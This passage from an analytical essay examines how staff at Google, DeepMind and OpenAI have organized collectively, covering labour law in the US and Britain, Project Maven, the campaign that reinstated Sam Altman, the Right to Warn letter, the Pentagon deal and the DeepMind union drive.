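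Staff could lose such promises more easily than ordinary terms. When an American union contract expires, the company usually has to maintain pay and other mandatory terms while it negotiates a new one, but it can drop most terms on subjects it was never required to bargain over. So the release clause might disappear just as AI was making researchers less necessary. Staff could reduce this risk by asking for a long contract, or for a separate agreement that didn't expire with the main one.

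In Britain, courts usually treat an agreement between a union and an employer as morally binding but not legally enforceable. Terms about an individual's job can become part of that person's employment contract, which a court can enforce. A right to refuse a project could be enforced this way. A promise to delay a release probably couldn't, because it concerns the company's product rather than an individual's job. To make that promise enforceable, the union would have to get the company to state in writing that the agreement was legally binding.

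A lab might prefer a staff committee to a union contract. American law restricts this, because employers may not control or finance an organization that represents employees in dealing with them over working conditions. In 1992 the labour board ruled against a company that had set up committees of employees and managers to discuss issues such as pay and absences. A committee that dealt only with model releases might be lawful, because releases probably aren't working conditions, which is also why staff can't force the company to bargain over them. If the committee began discussing whether the company should punish an engineer for reporting a failed test, the lab would need legal advice.

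## What AI lab staff have done together so far

A lab can probably refuse to bargain over when it releases a model or which customers it accepts, so staff who want a say in these decisions have to rely mostly on pressuring the company. Staff at Google and OpenAI have done this repeatedly since 2018, with mixed results. One campaign brought back OpenAI's chief executive within five days, while another failed to stop Google from signing a contract. Most of the campaigns were about military work, control of the company or the freedom to criticize it.

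### Project Maven

In 2018 Google staff learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". They made up roughly 5% of the 85,000 people who then worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), several also resigned, and the protest eventually forced Google to abandon the contract.

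Besides dropping the contract, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This was less than staff had asked for in their letter, since Google could still do other kinds of military work, but it gave them a public promise to point to later.

The signatories took only a small risk. Google was growing quickly, an unhappy engineer could easily find another job, and management could hardly punish 4,000 people. Giving in also cost Google little. An executive had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, about what Alphabet then took in every 45 minutes. Internal emails suggested that the work could grow to $250 million a year, but even that was a tiny share of the company's revenue. The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors.

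Google never went back to that contract, but its pledge on weapons and surveillance lasted less than seven years. In February 2025, according to Nolan, the company quietly removed the pledge from its public website. The pledge staff had won was company policy, which Google could change without asking them. A promise in a union contract might also have expired by then, but Google would at least have had to tell the union that it wanted to drop it.

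Former and current employees told Nolan that they had also lost much of the leverage they had in 2018, and blamed cost-cutting, spending on AI, and layoffs across the technology industry.

### How OpenAI's staff brought back Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Over the next few days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate him and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered them all jobs. Altman was back within five days and still runs the company three years later. Three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

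This episode is the clearest example of a frontier lab's staff forcing it to do something. They had no union, no contract and no legal right to bargain over who ran the company. Scott Alexander argues that scarce researchers can make a lab negotiate without legal backing. His argument fits this case well, because a board left with 70 employees would have controlled very little.

However, the staff had an advantage they would probably lack in a dispute over safety. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they could threaten to leave together without risking unemployment. This made their threat more believable than a pledge to resign over safety would be.

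The other was that most of them stood to gain financially from winning. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Suppose an employee planned to sell $1 million of shares, and thought the sale had a 90% chance of going ahead if Altman returned but only a 20% chance if he didn't. Altman's return would raise the employee's expected proceeds by $700,000. Delaying a model would usually cost employees money.

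The staff also used their power against OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to restrain the company by putting its mission ahead of profit. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. A law firm's review for the new board found that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. Even if the old board handled the matter badly, sceptics can reasonably cite the case as an example of organized staff weakening a lab's oversight.

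About 91% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter supporting Altman, while Andrew Trask counts 3.3% who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI. Many employees may never have been asked to sign the later letter, so the comparison could exaggerate the difference in concern. Still, the gap is so wide that it is hard to argue staff would unite as readily to slow the company down as they did to save their chief executive.

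### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign, helped expose the practice.

Altman apologized and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within days the company told former employees that it would not do so, and released most of them from their promises. This was a valuable win, but it came mainly from one person's refusal and a journalist's reporting, and former staff acted as a group only afterwards.

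On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organization
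- a culture that lets staff criticize the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Six months earlier, more than 700 people at the company had put their names to the letter for Altman. Fear of retaliation probably explains some of that difference. The number of people who signed for Altman protected each of them, whereas anyone at OpenAI who signed openly in June would have been one of at most five current employees to do so.

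Companies and lawmakers later adopted parts of what the letter asked for. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later in 2024. SB 53 requires anonymous internal channels, which resemble the letter's second principle but don't have to reach an independent organization. It isn't clear how much of this the letter caused, because lawmakers were also considering the exit agreements and several resignations.

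The fourth principle got the least response. SB 53 doesn't cover reports to journalists, and no leading lab is known to have promised to tolerate them. Labs were also slow to adopt the first principle. Two of the signatories had worked at DeepMind, but more than two years later, many of its researchers were still bound by a lifelong ban on disparaging the company.

### The Pentagon deal

In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. Later that month, Google agreed to let the Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", Nolan reports. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) counts seven AI companies that reached such agreements.

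Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson who said the company was proud to support national security and still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Critics told Nolan that the deal contained few enforceable limits on either use.

The 2018 protest may have succeeded where this one failed partly because a larger share of employees signed its letter. Alphabet had more than twice as many employees as in 2018, but less than a sixth as many signed this letter, or about 0.3% of the workforce compared with 5% for Project Maven.

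Google also had more to lose by agreeing with its staff in 2026 than in 2018. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Nolan writes, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a staff protest would cost Google $50 million in resignations and lost work. In 2018, Google could end the protest by giving up a $9 million contract. If refusing the Pentagon in 2026 carried a 10% chance of a punishment that cost $5 billion, giving in to staff would cost an expected $500 million, ten times as much as the protest, so the same protest would no longer be enough to change Google's decision.

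Private persuasion did no better. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, describes trying it in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026. Turner wrote a proposed set of red lines and oversight rules for government AI contracts, had experts in military and surveillance law review it, and discussed the matter over lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean was a fairly sympathetic listener, having signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. According to Turner, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, but the company signed the deal without evaluating the proposal, and Turner then left.

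An employee with access to one of Google's most respected scientists achieved no more than 600 people did with a letter. This is some evidence against the idea that well-connected researchers don't need an organization because they can talk to the leadership. It is also evidence that neither approach works well when the government is pushing for the opposite.

Google staff were more willing to organize over their jobs. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* describes a July 2026 petition that drew more than seven times as many signatures as the letter on classified work. People may have had longer to sign it, and demanding job security is less contentious than opposing the Pentagon. Still, we would expect this difference from the median-member problem. A union of all Google's staff would probably hear much more from its members about layoffs than about weapons.

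### The union drive at DeepMind

Google staff in Britain had started campaigning for a union before the military deal. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* attributes the campaign to the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganizations, and concerns about pay, performance reviews and discipline. Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU) ran the campaign jointly and asked staff across Google's British operations to sign a petition.

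The petition handled names much like the confidential signature scheme described earlier. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* promises that Google will never see who signed and that the unions will share the names only with the public bodies that check support for recognition. The two unions had applied for recognition at Google UK in an earlier case, which the Central Arbitration Committee published in November 2025 (*CAC Outcome*, 2025). Google DeepMind told Nolan in May 2026 that neither it nor Google UK had a recognized union, so that application had not led to recognition.

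The drive at DeepMind's London office had a different cause. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, dates it to February 2025, when Google removed its pledge on weapons. One employee told WIRED that the company had "made a big deal about the principles, the red lines" when they joined. Two others told Steinhorn that they were partly inspired by Serbia's student movement, which had no public leaders. Anonymity protects the organizers but makes it harder for undecided colleagues to know whom they would be electing to speak for them.

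In May 2026 the CWU announced that its members at DeepMind had voted by 98% to seek recognition. Only union members could vote, though some headlines, including Semafor's, described it as a vote by DeepMind's British staff. Google DeepMind was therefore right to tell Nolan that staff as a whole had not yet voted to unionize. AInauten's *Google DeepMind in talks with UK unions amid staff concern* reports that several hundred members voted.

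The union-represented staff want Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries. According to Nolan, they also demand that Google restore the pledge it removed in 2025, create an independent body to oversee ethics, and let individual employees refuse projects on moral grounds.

The demand over Israel may be particularly hard to meet. In 2021, Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply Israel with cloud computing. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that the contract forbids either company to shut down the service or deny it to particular parts of the Israeli government. Google says the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military uses. If Breese is right about the terms, Google's managers might have to break the contract to meet the demand, even if they agreed with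 it. Staff would have had a better chance of success before Google signed.

An individual right to refuse would avoid that problem, because Google could keep the contract and assign willing employees to it. For the same reason, the right would do little to stop the work unless many employees refused.

### From the refusal to the ballot

Staff gave Google ten working days to recognize the unions or agree to mediated negotiations. On May 19 the company declined recognition in a letter to the CWU but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The union welcomed the offer and expected a formal ballot within months.

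Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that Google's offer allowed 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend, before the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee. The initial period would have ended in mid-June, but the unions didn't apply until November 12. By then Google had delayed the legal process by several months without conceding anything, although the unions may have used the time to recruit.

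Steinhorn's interviewees said management also tried to discourage support by arguing that unions weren't democratic. The interviewees thought this didn't work, and DeepMind moved on to its current legal argument about what bargaining can cover.

On the day of the application, the organizers emailed all of DeepMind's British staff and urged them to take part in the ballot. They wrote that they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". According to Bot Mutiny, they also hope that OpenAI and Anthropic employees in Britain will follow their example. But in their earlier petition at Google, the unions asked to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, in line with the British statute. Unite promises on its campaign page to answer whether that is "too limiting".

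Sources differ on how many people the union would represent. The CWU says more than 1,000, and Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles. Steinhorn's more recent figure is 1,200. The number may still change, because the committee will decide which jobs belong in the group if the two sides can't agree.

Suppose 300 union members voted in May, which would fit "several hundred", and the 294 who voted yes do so again. If 600 of 1,200 eligible employees vote, the union needs 301 votes, seven more than it got in May. If 1,080 vote, it needs 541, or 247 more. The organizers told Steinhorn they hope more than half of the office will vote. A low turnout might make it easier to win, but management would find it easier to ignore a union that only a quarter of eligible employees had voted for.

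On December 1, Steinhorn wrote that the vote would take place soon but gave no date. The drive has already gone further than any earlier attempt at a frontier lab. Only 3.7% of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, and Steinhorn puts the figure for workers in other industries at 10%.

DeepMind's American staff can't vote in the British ballot, but one reader of Steinhorn's article pointed out that they can join the Alphabet Workers Union, which campaigns without recognition from the company.

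So far the organizers have threatened more action than they have taken. The CWU told Nolan that the wider campaign included protests and research strikes. But Sofia Liguori, the former DeepMind researcher who thinks labs couldn't withstand strikes, told Steinhorn that staff weren't close to striking. The organizers therefore haven't yet tested whether DeepMind would give in to a strike.

### Liguori and the lifelong clause

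Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. According to Breese, her activism began the day she returned to work after having her first child. She came to think of her project as "the nice face of the devil", because colleagues talked about the good that AI could do without mentioning Project Nimbus.

*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori stopped work the day after Google announced its Pentagon deal, using a combination of sick leave and holiday. She struck alone, and there is no sign that the strike affected the company's plans. She resigned in October. In her farewell letter to colleagues, she objected to military work and also called racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions "a terrible idea".

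Liguori had much more effect when she published DeepMind's lifelong non-disparagement clause. Publishing it may have exposed her to legal action. She told Steinhorn that she had looked into other frontier labs and found none with a clause that restrictive.

DeepMind staff responded to the disclosure together almost immediately. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Staff also petitioned management to remove the clause, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

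Google told the Post that it did not plan to enforce the clause after people left. British law would also limit enforcement, because a contract can't stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure. But even an unenforceable clause can keep people quiet. One employee told the Post that if the clause wasn't enforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Someone deciding whether to warn the public about a model would have to be confident both that the warning counted as a protected disclosure and that Google would keep its word.

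By early November, Google had begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but had not changed old ones, according to The A.V. Club. Breese credits Liguori with helping to force a reversal on gagging former staff. Existing contracts were still under review on December 1, according to Steinhorn, so the people who already knew most about Google's models had not yet fully benefited.

It's hard to say how much of this was the group's doing and how much was Liguori's alone. She supplied the publicity, and management learned from the petition and discussion that the clause bothered current employees too. Current employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity may also have made management more cautious towards the union. If so, a resignation strengthened the bargaining position of those who stayed, an effect that people tend to overlook when they argue about whether worried staff should quit or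 stay.

### What the campaigns were about

The table sorts the main episodes by subject. It leaves out the petition on layoffs.

| Campaign | Subject | Who took part | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Military use | About 4,000 Google staff | Google dropped the contract, but its weapons pledge lasted less than seven years |
| Protests over Project Nimbus, 2024 | Military use | Google staff, 50 of whom it fired | The contract continues |
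| Letter against classified work, 2026 | Military use | More than 600 Google staff | Google signed the Pentagon deal |
| DeepMind union drive, 2026 | Military use and ethics oversight | Several hundred union members | Ballot expected |
| Letter for Sam Altman, 2023 | Governance | More than 700 OpenAI staff | Altman is still chief executive |
| Letter on pacing AI, 2026 | Governance of the industry | More than 1,300 staff of rival labs | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, but it asked no lab to slow down at that point |
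| Right to Warn, 2024 | Speech rights | 13 current and former staff | Companies and California adopted parts of it |
| DeepMind's lifelong clause, 2026 | Speech rights | Dozens of staff, after one resigned | Gone from new contracts, under review in old ones |

None of these eight campaigns asked a lab to fix a particular technical fault, run a particular test or hold back a particular model until it was safer. The Right to Warn letter came close, because its demands would have made such faults easier to report. The letter on pacing AI was about technical dangers, but it was addressed to the government. OpenAI's staff don't seem to have made a joint public demand for specific repairs after the Hugging Face break-in, though they may have made one privately.

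Public campaigns, however, are a biased sample of what staff have done together. A military contract is a single decision that outsiders can understand, and journalists often already know about it. A gap in a monitoring system is usually confidential, and perhaps only a dozen people understand it. If those people went to their manager together and got it fixed, nobody outside the company would hear about it. Labs also have safety teams whose job is to raise technical problems, but no team whose job is to oppose military contracts. Staff may therefore have organized mainly over issues that ordinary channels didn't help with.

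We can learn more from the record about which concessions are easy for labs to make. OpenAI released most former staff from their exit agreements within days, and DeepMind began changing its contracts within weeks of Liguori's resignation. Neither company had to delay a product or give up revenue. Both changes make it easier to talk about a safety problem, but neither requires anyone to fix one, and fixing a serious problem could cost a lab far more than rewriting a contract.

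One DeepMind researcher, who hopes the union will go further, told Nolan that staff might regain leverage through a seat in the company's ethics reviews, AI reviews or deployment decisions, or even on Alphabet's board. A representative who took part in deployment decisions could see a model's test results before its release and object while there was still time to act on them. Google hasn't offered such a seat, and the arbitration committee can't require it to.
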